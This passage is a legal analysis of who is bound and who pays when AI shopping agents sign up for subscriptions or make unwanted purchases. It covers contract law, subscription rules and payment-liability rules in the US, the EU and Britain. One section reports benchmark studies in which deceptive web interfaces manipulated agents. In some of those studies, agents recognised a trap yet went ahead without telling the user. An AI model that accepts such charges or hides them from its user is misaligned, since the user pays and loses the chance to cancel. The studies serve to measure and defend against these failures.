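The majority looked at what Boonen knew from the time he programmed the software until the trades took place. The software was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so its actions reflected decisions Boonen had already made. The majority therefore asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such mistakes. The trial judge had found that Boonen set it mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected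 happened, and that he thought such a trade unlikely. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an urgent email about a "database breakdown". The majority thought someone who had planned to exploit the error would not have reacted this way.

In the subscription dispute, the firm is in the position of Quoine's customers, so the knowledge that matters is the data service's. If the agent accepted the trial on the page because it wrongly assumed that the firm wanted one, the firm is no better off than the trainer with the oats. The firm has a better argument if the agent misread a term, for example by thinking that the firm could cancel monthly when the contract had a 12-month minimum, but the service must also have known about the misreading. *Quoine* would be most useful against a seller that had designed its page to exploit software's mistakes. A court could then find that the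 seller had the necessary knowledge even though no person saw the particular order.

American law may be slightly more generous. UETA's comments cite a rule that lets a mistaken party avoid a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party does not bear the risk of it. A supplier that receives two identical $30 orders 30 seconds apart arguably has reason to suspect a mistake. The supplier could respond that a firm takes on that risk when it gives software a card without limits.

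The reasoning in *Quoine* fits a language model less well. Given the same web page, a model can act differently on different occasions, and its programmers may never have considered the action it takes. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* examines whose state of mind should then count. Suppose a seller's AI sales agent detects that a customer has misread the price and completes the sale anyway. The seller's programmers did not know about the mistake, so a court that considered only their knowledge would let the seller keep the money.

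### The UN model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws for countries to enact, approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that don't behave deterministically.

Under article 7, the two sides can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, a court should consider who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited from it. That would usually be the firm on all three counts, even though another company built the agent and runs the model. The firm couldn't avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected, but attribution does not settle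 whether the firm is liable. Article 7 also does not displace the law of agency, according to the guide.

Article 8 covers unexpected actions. It is optional, because UNCITRAL's delegates thought that existing law could deal with the problem and that a special rule might interfere with it. If a country adopts it, the other side can't rely on an automated action when both of these are true:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
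- The other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The data service could probably still rely on the sign-up, because one customer starting one trial is not suspicious. If the agent had started 200 trials for a firm with six employees, the service should have noticed. Article 8 might also have helped Quoine's customers, since a court could ask what a reasonable trader in B2C2's position would have known about a price 250 times the market rate. That question is closer to the imaginary meeting that the Singapore court rejected.

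The rule has a serious gap because it applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". A seller could add a clause to its standard terms making customers responsible for everything their software does, and the agent might accept that clause along with the rest. A court would then have to decide whether the customer could lose the right to dispute the agent's acceptance through that same acceptance.

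Other reformers also favour settling these questions by contract. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for contracts between businesses, which the institute had not approved as of May 28. Model terms suit companies that trade with each other regularly, but a small firm buying one report will almost always have to accept the seller's terms.

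### How far the user should be bound

There are three competing views on when the user should be bound. The first would hold the user to everything the agent accepts. The second would hold the user only to what falls within the limits of agency law. The third would release the user only from actions that were unexpected and that the seller had reason to question. They give the following results in the data-service example, leaving aside the law of mistake and later ratification.

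| What the agent does | User always bound | Agency limits | Reasonable expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the $30 report | Bound | Probably bound | Bound |
| Starts one trial, and nothing looks unusual to the seller | Bound | Probably not bound, unless the firm made the agent look authorised | Probably bound |
| Starts a trial after the firm told the seller that it wanted no subscriptions | Bound | Not bound | Probably not bound |
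| Starts 200 trials for a firm with six employees | Bound | Not bound | Probably not bound |

Holding the user to everything the agent accepts is simple, and it protects sellers who can't see what the user told the agent. The user also chose the agent, benefits from it and can restrict its access to money. UNCITRAL's guide likewise starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system does.

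Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes an objection to binding the user from the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show the "objectively manifested intent" that a contractual promise requires. A seller can reply that contract law depends on how the user's conduct appeared from outside, and that a completed order form isn't vague. That reply fails when the seller can see that something is wrong. A rule that always bound the user would let the seller keep the money from all 200 trials, and would reward sellers whose pages confuse software.

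Agency limits are attractive because they would treat human and software agents consistently. If a firm sends a junior employee to buy a report, it isn't automatically bound by a year's subscription that the employee signs up for. It seems odd that the firm should be worse off for sending software with similar freedom to choose. Kolt (2026) also applies agency law and theory to AI agents, because they raise familiar problems of discretion and loyalty. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act so quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

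If a human agent lacked authority and the seller can't hold the principal to the contract, the seller can often claim against the agent. An AI agent has no money, so the seller would bear the whole loss because of private instructions it had never seen. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, partly through the interfaces that control what an agent can do on another company's system.

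*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, and software that checks the agent's legal authority each time it acts. A seller could then refuse a subscription that the firm had not authorised. The paper acknowledges that parties outside the system limit the scheme and that it still needs testing.

Under the third view, the user bears the loss in ordinary cases, because the user can restrict the agent, but the seller bears it when the seller could have noticed the problem. This seems the fairest of the three views, but it may protect users less as agents' mistakes become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, in negligence law, published incidents make harm from agents foreseeable even when nobody could have predicted the particular act. A seller could adapt that argument to article 8 and say that anyone who gives an agent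 a card should expect some unwanted subscriptions. Courts could limit the argument by asking whether the user should have expected this kind of purchase at this price, rather than mistakes in general.

American courts could reach similar results without new legislation. They could treat the sign-up as the firm's act under UETA, then apply the law of mistake when the seller had reason to know of the mistake. An ordinary trial subscription with clearly displayed terms would then probably bind the firm, even though nobody there wanted it.

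## Free trials, renewals and silence

If the trial binds the firm, the data service will automatically start charging $49 a month after seven days. People who find such a charge on a bank statement often say they never agreed to it. The old contract-law rule that silence is not acceptance seldom defeats a renewal, even though it seems to support their objection.

### When silence counts as acceptance

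A buyer can't bind someone just by announcing that silence will count as acceptance. The leading English case is *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse was negotiating to buy a horse from his nephew John, and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider it his for £30 15s. John was content to sell but did not reply. He told Bindley, the auctioneer selling his other stock, to keep that horse back, but Bindley sold it by mistake. Felthouse sued Bindley and lost, because he had never owned the horse.

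American law starts with the same rule. Williston, in *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, writes that someone who receives an offer generally has a right not to reply. So if a supplier emails to say that the firm will be subscribed unless it objects by Friday, the firm can ignore the email.

Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts gives three exceptions to the general rule that silence does not count as accepting an offer. *Exceptions* (2016), a textbook chapter, explains them.

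- **Taking the benefit.** A homeowner who silently lets a carpenter repair a collapsing porch, knowing that the carpenter expects payment, has to pay. Verio was in a similar position when its robot kept collecting Register.com's data.
- **Intending to accept.** If the offer says that no reply is needed, a customer who stays silent and means to accept has accepted. This is hard to apply when only software has read the offer.
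- **Earlier dealings.** If a firm has received and paid for a new report every year without replying to the supplier's offer, the supplier can reasonably expect it to speak up when it doesn't want the next one.

A long enough silence can also count as acceptance in England. In *Rust v Abbey Life*, the Court of Appeal inferred that a customer had accepted an insurance policy after not rejecting it for seven months.

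### Why a renewal needs no new agreement

In *Explaining negative option billing*, Rijo (2026) uses the phrase for any sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. Automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions both work this way. The customer agreed to the later charges at sign-up, so the seller doesn't need silence to count as acceptance. Staying silent only means not using a right to cancel.

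The firm's arguments about authority and mistake therefore have to concern the agent's original click. If that click bound the firm, the firm can't rely on *Felthouse* in later months. It might be able to if the service added something the first contract didn't provide for, such as a second database at an extra price.

Suppose the agent signs up on October 1. The firm pays nothing that day, so a spending limit that counts only that day's charges would not block the trial. The first $49 payment is due on October 8, and the twelfth, which completes the $588 minimum, is due on September 8 of the following year. After that, the contract may continue month to month or renew for another full year, depending on its terms.

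| When somebody at the firm cancels | No minimum term | 12-month minimum, then monthly | 12-month minimum, renewed yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the trial | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| After the 3rd payment | $147 | $588 | $588 |
| After the 14th payment | $686 | $686 | $1,176 |

With a minimum term, nearly all of the loss depends on whether somebody hears about the trial in its first week. The agent finishes the sign-up in minutes. It may still be checking for the October report when the trial ends, but it isn't tracking the renewal date. Unless the agent told someone about the trial, the firm may not learn of it until the $49 charge appears, and by then it owes the other $539 as well.

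### What American law requires of sellers

Congress passed the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, known as ROSCA, in 2010. Before an online seller can charge a consumer through a negative option, it must do three things:

- Disclose all the material terms clearly and conspicuously before it takes the customer's billing information.
- Get the customer's express informed consent before it charges them.
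- Provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce ROSCA. It gives customers no right to sue.

In 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, which would also have made cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, shortly before its main provisions were due to take effect. According to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*, the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires. In February 2026 the FTC restored its older 1973 rule. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), that rule covers product-of-the-month plans, in which a seller ships goods and bills for them unless the customer refuses in time. It does not cover the data service's trial.

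In March 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a new click-to-cancel rule, and the law firm BCLP expects the process to take years. The agency still enforces ROSCA, and Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) counts roughly 30 states with their own measures. New York City has had a click-to-cancel rule since October 1, 2026, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026).

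In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had violated ROSCA by enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to leave. Of that, $1.5 billion was for refunds. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, which Amazon can no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

A plain button helps an agent as much as a person, but it is harder to say what informed consent means when an agent clicks it. Suppose the data service displayed the price and the 12-month minimum next to the button, and the agent read both without telling the user. The user could argue that no person was informed. The service would reply that it disclosed everything and could not tell who was reading. That defense would probably succeed, because ROSCA regulates what sellers do. The user could still cancel easily,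 which would end a monthly subscription but not a properly disclosed minimum term.

If the seller hid the renewal terms in faint grey text, the user has a better case, though the seller could again point to the agent's log.

### The European order button

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, the button that places a paid online order must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the consumer is not bound. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the text around it. In *Conny* (2024), it applied the rule to an order where payment depended on a later condition. A button marked "Start free trial" is therefore probably not enough when the trial turns into a paid subscription.

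The rule requiring a payment warning on the order button suits software better than any other disclosure rule. The agent has to click the button, so it can't miss the warning because of bad scrolling or a small font. A few lines of ordinary code could make an agent stop at any button that mentions payment. If the label is wrong, the consumer isn't bound, whatever the agent read elsewhere on the page. But the rule doesn't protect a consumer whose agent clicks a correctly labelled button without telling anyone.

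The consumer may still be able to withdraw, because EU law gives consumers 14 days to leave most online contracts without giving a reason. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. For a trial that becomes a paid subscription, the Court of Justice held in *Sofatutor* (2023) that the 14 days run only once, from the start of the trial, provided the seller made the later price clear at the outset. A consumer whose agent signed up on October 1 would have until October 15 to withdraw, a week after the first payment.

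An agent can give up its user's right to withdraw without noticing. For digital content, the right ends when supply begins if the consumer has expressly asked for immediate access and acknowledged that they will lose the right. Sellers usually collect this consent with a tick box. An agent that ticks every box required to get the September report could start the subscription and give up the user's easiest way out of it within the same minute.

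### The British subscription rules

Britain is about to add protections that apply later in a contract. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires clear information before sign-up and regular reminders. The reminders are required particularly before a trial or a contract of 12 months or more renews, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Consumers will also get a new 14-day cooling-off period after such a renewal.

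The government has moved the start date several times. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) give it as January 1, 2027, but they were still a draft in early December 2026 and needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament. They do not cover contracts made before the start date.

Unwanted subscriptions are already common among people who sign up for themselves. *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’* (Mann, 2026) reports government estimates that consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, and would save an average of £14 a month on each. That implies about 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or one in every 16 of the 155 million in the UK.

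A reminder helps an agent's user only if it reaches a person. If the agent registered with its own inbox, the user won't see the seller's notices, even if they are all sent on time. The agent might read them, but only if it is still running and someone has told it to check.

The new cooling-off period is more useful because it doesn't depend on who read what. A consumer can waive the initial right to cancel digital content, as under EU law, according to Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*. The law firm Reed Smith explains that consumers cannot waive the later right, which applies after a trial ends, and that they get a proportionate refund if they use it. A consumer who first learned of the trial from a £40 charge could still cancel if they checked their statement within two weeks.

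None of this would help the firm in the example, because the European and British rules protect consumers. Subscription Compass' *Free trial to paid subscription rules in the UK* quotes a definition that covers only supplies "to a consumer". A sole trader who sends an agent to buy a business report could lack all these rights, even if a hobbyist buying the same subscription would have them.

### How web agents handle trial offers and preselected extras

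Designers call a page a dark pattern if it steers people into choices that benefit the company at their expense. Estimates of how common dark patterns are vary with what researchers look at. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites a study that found them on 11% of shopping sites. A 2024 review by the FTC and its foreign counterparts concentrated on subscription services and found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps it checked.

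Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites (shopping, news, music and health) with 14 dark patterns they could switch on and off. One was a pop-up for a premium trial that would eventually charge the saved card. The agent could accept with a "continue" button, but to refuse it had to open "more options" and choose "I don't want benefits". Another pattern silently added a warranty to the cart.

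In one study, six web agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, attempted each of 88 combinations of task and dark pattern three times. The agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time. The rate was 34% for the two patterns classed as sneaking, which were a hidden warranty and a news site that demanded a needless free trial.

Those averages make the agents look more careful than they were. Some of the weaker ones avoided the warranty because they never reached the checkout. BrowserUse, a more capable agent, fell for the dark pattern in 77% of the tasks it completed. For Skyvern, another capable agent, the figure was 72%.

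Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, compared agents with people, using 600 generated tasks and 100 from archived real websites. They recruited 200 people to do the same kinds of task without warning them. The table gives results for the generated tasks. "Sneaking" covers extras the site preselected or added to the cart, and fees that appeared only at checkout.

| | Fell for sneaking | Fell for any dark pattern |
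|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| People | 54.5% | 31.0% |

People did far better than the agents overall, but they did worst on sneaking, where o3 slightly beat them. Preselected extras work on anyone who doesn't check for them, so a user who takes over the checkout from an agent may not save much money.

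Larger models were more susceptible. Across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, the rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. This may again be partly because small models often get stuck, as the smallest completed only 12% of its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more susceptible when given more room to reason, but the transcripts suggest a different cause. The model dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing when it reasoned little. When it reasoned more, it closed the pop-up, later treated it as a possible sign of quality, and bought that air fryer.

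Cuvin and colleagues warned agents about dark patterns by adding descriptions and examples to their instructions, which reduced the patterns' effect by an average of 12%. A second model that pointed out suspicious parts of the page reduced it by 29%. One agent that had been given the instructions still clicked accept on some terms and conditions, reasoning that "nobody reads these, but I'll humor them".

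Specific instructions prevented unwanted purchases much better than general warnings did. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave five models 45 shopping tasks and slipped an extra item, such as a donation, into the cart. With only a warning that websites might not be trustworthy, every model bought the extra item every time it got that far. With an instruction to check that the cart held only what the user had asked for, the rate fell to between 11% and 27%.

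Some models completed fewer tasks under the rule. GPT-5.1 completed 53% with the general warning and only 9% with the rule, mostly because it was meant to stop when it found a problem. GPT-4o completed about as many as before. A similar rule about the total price had little effect. When the site inflated the total by 20%, GPT-5.1 paid every time, even though it had been instructed to compare the total with the items. Ordinary code could add up the items every time before the agent pays.

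All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) reran two of the benchmarks in September 2026. On the websites that Ersoy and colleagues built, its agent, with no special defence, fell for 29.5% of single dark patterns. It completed 81% of those tasks, so it wasn't avoiding the traps by getting stuck. With several dark patterns at once, the rate was 54.4%. The improvement may be real, but the agents and models both differed, so comparing the two sets of figures isn't a clean measure of progress.

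An agent may also notice the trick and go ahead anyway. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had agents write down their reasons before each action, and found that even agents that recognised a dark pattern often prioritised finishing the task. This is the worst case for the user, because the agent noticed the trick without telling them.

Under EU law, a consumer can reclaim a payment for an extra that the seller preselected and the consumer had to reject to avoid, whether or not the agent noticed it. This covers a warranty preselected in the cart, but not a subscription that the agent chose by clicking "continue".

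### What the agent should report after a sign-up

An agent that signs up for anything should tell the user before it reports the task as finished, and should put the deadline first. For the data service, a useful message would be:

> I started a free trial to get the September report. Unless you cancel by October 7, you will owe $49 a month for at least 12 months, or at least $588. You can cancel under Account, then Billing. The service will send renewal notices to the office email address.

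The agent should also save a fuller record somewhere that a person can find without it:

- **Price:** what the user paid today, what each later payment will be, and the card that the seller will charge.
- **Dates:** when the trial ends, when the first payment is due, and when the contract renews.
- **Minimum term:** its length, the total the user will owe, and whether it starts again on renewal.
- **Cancellation:** the link or address, any notice period, and any right to withdraw that the agent gave up.
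- **Evidence:** a copy of the terms and of the page where the agent clicked.

The hour and time zone matter for a seven-day trial because some trials end at the same time of day they began. If the terms don't give a renewal date or a way to cancel, the agent should tell the user, who will need to ask the seller before the free trial ends.

When an agent starts a free trial for a firm, an entry on a person's calendar two days before the trial ends takes little effort and gives the firm time to decide whether it wants the subscription. A record in the agent's own conversation is not enough, because the next session may start without it and the user may have stopped using the agent by the time the subscription renews.

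## Who bears the loss from a charge nobody approved

When the firm notices the $49 charge, it can dispute the payment with its bank before anyone settles whether it has a contract with the data service. The bank may not return the money even if the customer never made a contract, and if it does reverse the charge, the customer may still owe the seller.

Whether the bank must refund a charge depends largely on the payment method. American law has one set of rules for debit cards and bank transfers and another for credit cards, while the EU and Britain start from whether the payer consented in both cases. Many of these rules protect only consumers, so a hobbyist who gives an agent the same task as a firm will often have more rights than the firm.

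### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

Regulation E is the set of federal rules for electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It limits how much a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines by three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated the transfer.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
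- The consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) rules define an access device as a card, code or other means of access to an account. A saved card number or a bank login would probably count.

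The exclusion applies even when the other person exceeds the consumer's permission. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who is allowed to make transfers but exceeds that authority, leaving the consumer "fully liable" for the transfers.

How this applies to an AI agent with saved credentials is unsettled. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, which would mean the consumer initiated the transfer. It could also treat the company that runs the agent as the other person. The exclusion would then apply, because the consumer furnished the card to that company. The consumer bears the loss under both readings.

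The consumer's best reply may be that they never furnished the card. An agent working in someone's browser might find a card that the user saved there years ago for something else. The bank would answer that giving an agent access to the browser means giving it everything saved there. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, carelessness alone doesn't increase a consumer's liability, so someone who writes a PIN on their card keeps their protection. But that person hasn't handed the card to anyone, while the agent's user did give it access to the browser.

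*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, treats who bears the loss as an open question and warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

The consumer has a much better case if a criminal takes over the agent. The CFPB gives the example of a thief who hacks into a consumer's phone and pays with the debit card in its mobile wallet, and it classes that transfer as unauthorised. A stranger who seizes control of a shopping agent is in much the same position. The outcome is less clear when a deceptive web page merely tricks the agent into buying something, because the agent then pays with credentials its user gave it.

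The consumer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly they report it. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits. For a lost or stolen card, the consumer owes at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and at most $500 if they take longer. If they haven't reported it 60 days after the bank sends the statement, they can owe the full amount of later transfers. If no card was lost or stolen, they owe nothing for transfers they report within the 60 days.

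The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, as Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. It normally has ten business days to investigate. If it credits the disputed money to the account in the meantime, it can take 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase at a shop's checkout.

Banks must also correct some errors unrelated to authority, including incorrect transfers. Sonbuchner (2021), in *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, gives the example of a merchant that accidentally charges a card twice for one purchase.

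None of this helps the firm, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z, the equivalent for credit cards, uses a different test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) treats a use as unauthorised if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50. State law determines whether the user had authority, so the firm's arguments about whether the agent could bind the firm to a contract matter here too.

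The benefit can be indirect. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. The cardholder couldn't claim that later charges were unauthorised, even if a third person had made them.

For online purchases, the $50 limit often falls to zero. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* says a card issuer can't hold the cardholder liable when somebody without authority orders over the internet using only the details printed on the card, because the issuer can't identify the user. But the comment repeats the rule about family members and co-workers who exceed their authority, so the cardholder probably has to pay when an agent had permission to buy one thing and bought another.

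The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, including charges for something that they or their "designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, but doesn't have to complain to the seller first. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which can take up to 90 days. The word "designee" may hurt an agent's user. If the agent downloaded a report, for example, the seller can argue that it accepted the report on the user's behalf.

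When investigating a claim of unauthorized card use, the issuer may compare the purchase with the customer's usual spending, shops and delivery address. These checks work well against thieves but are nearly useless for detecting an agent's mistake, because the agent probably bought from a familiar shop and sent the goods to the customer's usual address.

A third route lets a cardholder raise against the issuer any claim they have against the seller, such as a complaint about hidden renewal terms. The charge must generally be more than $50 and come from a seller in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles, so the $49 renewal is too small to qualify.

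The firm is better protected with a credit card than with a bank account, because the $50 limit covers business cards. A company with ten or more employee cards can, however, agree to a higher limit with the issuer. The billing-error rules are for consumers, and BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) refers a banker asking about business cards to the card issuer's own rules.

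### Consent in the EU and Britain

Under article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer "has given consent to execute the payment transaction". Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 have almost the same rule. A court applying this rule doesn't have to decide whether software is a person or whether the customer provided a card.

Consent must take the form that the customer and the bank have agreed on, such as entering card details or approving a prompt. When an agent enters the details, the bank can argue that the customer consented through the agent. The customer can answer that they consented only to one €30 report. Under article 72, a record that somebody used the card correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

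Banks must also authenticate many online payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval has to apply to a specific amount and seller, so a customer who approves €45 in a banking app will struggle to deny consenting to it. EU rules allow exceptions for payments up to €30 and for later payments in a fixed-amount subscription. A bank could therefore let both €30 orders through without asking the customer to approve them. If it did, and the second payment was unauthorised, the customer would bear none of the loss unless they had acted fraudulently.

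Customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If somebody misused a card or login, the customer may have to bear up to €50, or £35 in Britain. A grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss, and a bank might argue that giving an agent a banking password is grossly negligent. That argument would fail for most online purchases in Britain, where customers bear no loss from an unauthorised purchase made at a distance unless they acted fraudulently themselves.

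British rules also give businesses with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover the same protection they give consumers. A six-employee firm in Leeds could have rights against its bank that the same firm in Ohio would not have.

### Three charges, three systems

Suppose the hobbyist's agent ordered the $30 report twice, started the $49 subscription and chose a $15 spreadsheet version of the report as an add-on. Nobody approved the second order, the subscription or the spreadsheet. The likely results follow, with the same figures in euros or pounds outside the United States.

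| Charge | US debit card | US credit card | EU or Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second $30 | Refund if the supplier charged one order twice, but probably not if the agent ordered twice | The same, with a further claim if the second report never arrived | Good case for a refund, since the customer wanted one payment |
| First $49 renewal | Uncertain, but the customer can stop later payments | Probably no refund if the sign-up was within the agent's authority | Probably no refund on a card, but a refund on request for a euro direct debit |
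| $15 add-on | Probably no refund | Probably no refund | Refund if the customer never consented to the amount, but not if they approved it in the bank's app |

Who bears the loss from the duplicate depends on whose mistake it was. If the agent sent two orders, the supplier filled both correctly and has a fair claim to $60. If both requests carried the same idempotency key, the supplier took two payments for what its system should have treated as one purchase. The key is useful evidence in that dispute, which is another reason for the agent to save it.

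The renewal differs from the other charges because the data service takes the money itself. For recurring transfers from a bank account, Regulation E requires an authorisation that the consumer has signed or similarly authenticated. The hobbyist could argue that a box ticked by software doesn't meet that requirement. The supplier would reply that electronic signatures are valid and that the agent was the hobbyist's tool. Either way, the hobbyist can stop the next payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due.

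A consumer who pays by euro direct debit, in which the seller collects money straight from a bank account, has eight weeks to reclaim a payment without giving a reason. This is the easiest refund in the table, but it does not cancel the contract. If the 12-month minimum is binding, the data service can still demand the $49 and sue the customer for it.

The add-on shows most clearly how the systems differ. In the United States, the case resembles the CFPB's co-worker example, because the customer gave the agent a card and the agent went too far. In the EU and Britain, the customer can deny consenting to that payment, and the bank has to prove that they did consent.

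### Chargebacks and the seller's side

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks also have their own refund process, called a chargeback. The customer's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence, such as a log of the order.

According to the Consumer Bankers Association, all the major American card networks voluntarily go further than the law requires. Cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised purchases and have extra chargeback rights. The networks cover the cost through the fees merchants pay to accept cards.

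Chargeback rules have separate categories for fraud, duplicate charges, cancelled subscriptions and goods that never arrived. If an agent had permission to shop and bought the wrong thing, the purchase doesn't fit any of them well. A customer who gave the agent the card for shopping can't truthfully report the purchase as fraud.

Someone has to pay for a refund, and the seller may have done nothing wrong. The data service received an order for a spreadsheet, delivered it and had no way to see what the hobbyist had told the agent. It can't take the file back. If its bank charges a $15 fee for each chargeback, a dispute over the $15 add-on costs it $30. Easy refunds would also tempt customers who regret a purchase to blame their agents, and the seller could rarely prove otherwise.

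The seller has a weaker case for keeping the $30 charged for the duplicate report, because a second copy of a file costs almost nothing to produce. Sellers can also prevent some disputes by asking for confirmation when an identical order arrives within seconds.

The agent's choice of payment method can remove these protections. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to pay with digital currencies to avoid card fees, and says it is unclear how Regulation E applies to them. If a seller offers 2% off for paying through a system such as x402, where the buyer cannot reverse a payment, an agent that accepts the offer saves its user 60 cents on the report, but the user loses the option of a chargeback.

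### What banks, card companies and regulators have said

In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, published principles for purchases by AI agents. *Your AI can shop for you*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, reports their warning that customers who authorise an agent to buy things may have to pay the charges if the agent misunderstands them. The banks also want each purchase to carry a record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record could help the customer as much as the bank. If it showed that the customer had asked for "one report, no subscriptions", the bank would find it harder to argue that the customer had approved a subscription renewal.

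The banks have an interest in this warning, since they would have to handle the disputes and pay some of the refunds. They have also begun to restrict agents. In October, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that big American banks would let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. That should prevent some losses from bank transfers, but it doesn't stop an agent from entering a card number at a shop's checkout.

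American Express, by contrast, is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, says it wants to "offer clarity" to people who ask agents to buy things for them. The company has a commercial reason to be generous while such purchases are rare, because customers may choose its card for their agents. Visa is building spending limits and approval controls into its payment systems for agents, according to KSL, but these address mistakes before payment and don't cover refunds.

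AI companies have tended to leave refunds to the merchant. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said the merchant would handle orders, payments and fulfilment. A customer could try to sue the company that made the agent, but participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many would sue over small sums. Legal fees could easily exceed a $49 loss, and arbitration clauses often prevent customers from suing as a group.

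Regulators have done little to settle who bears the loss. The association found that, as of January 2026, federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents and had not indicated that they soon would. Benton's articles, which the Federal Reserve published for banks in October 2025, explain Regulation E without mentioning AI agents. According to Farley's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation*, the British banking trade body UK Finance has told the Financial Conduct Authority that AI intermediaries could soon buy things for consumers.

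GLEIF (2026), which oversees identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate liability, but that proof of what the user delegated is missing. That is probably right for a dispute about the add-on, where the main question is what the customer instructed. It is less convincing for Regulation E, because even a perfect record wouldn't settle whether giving a card to software counts as furnishing it to a person.

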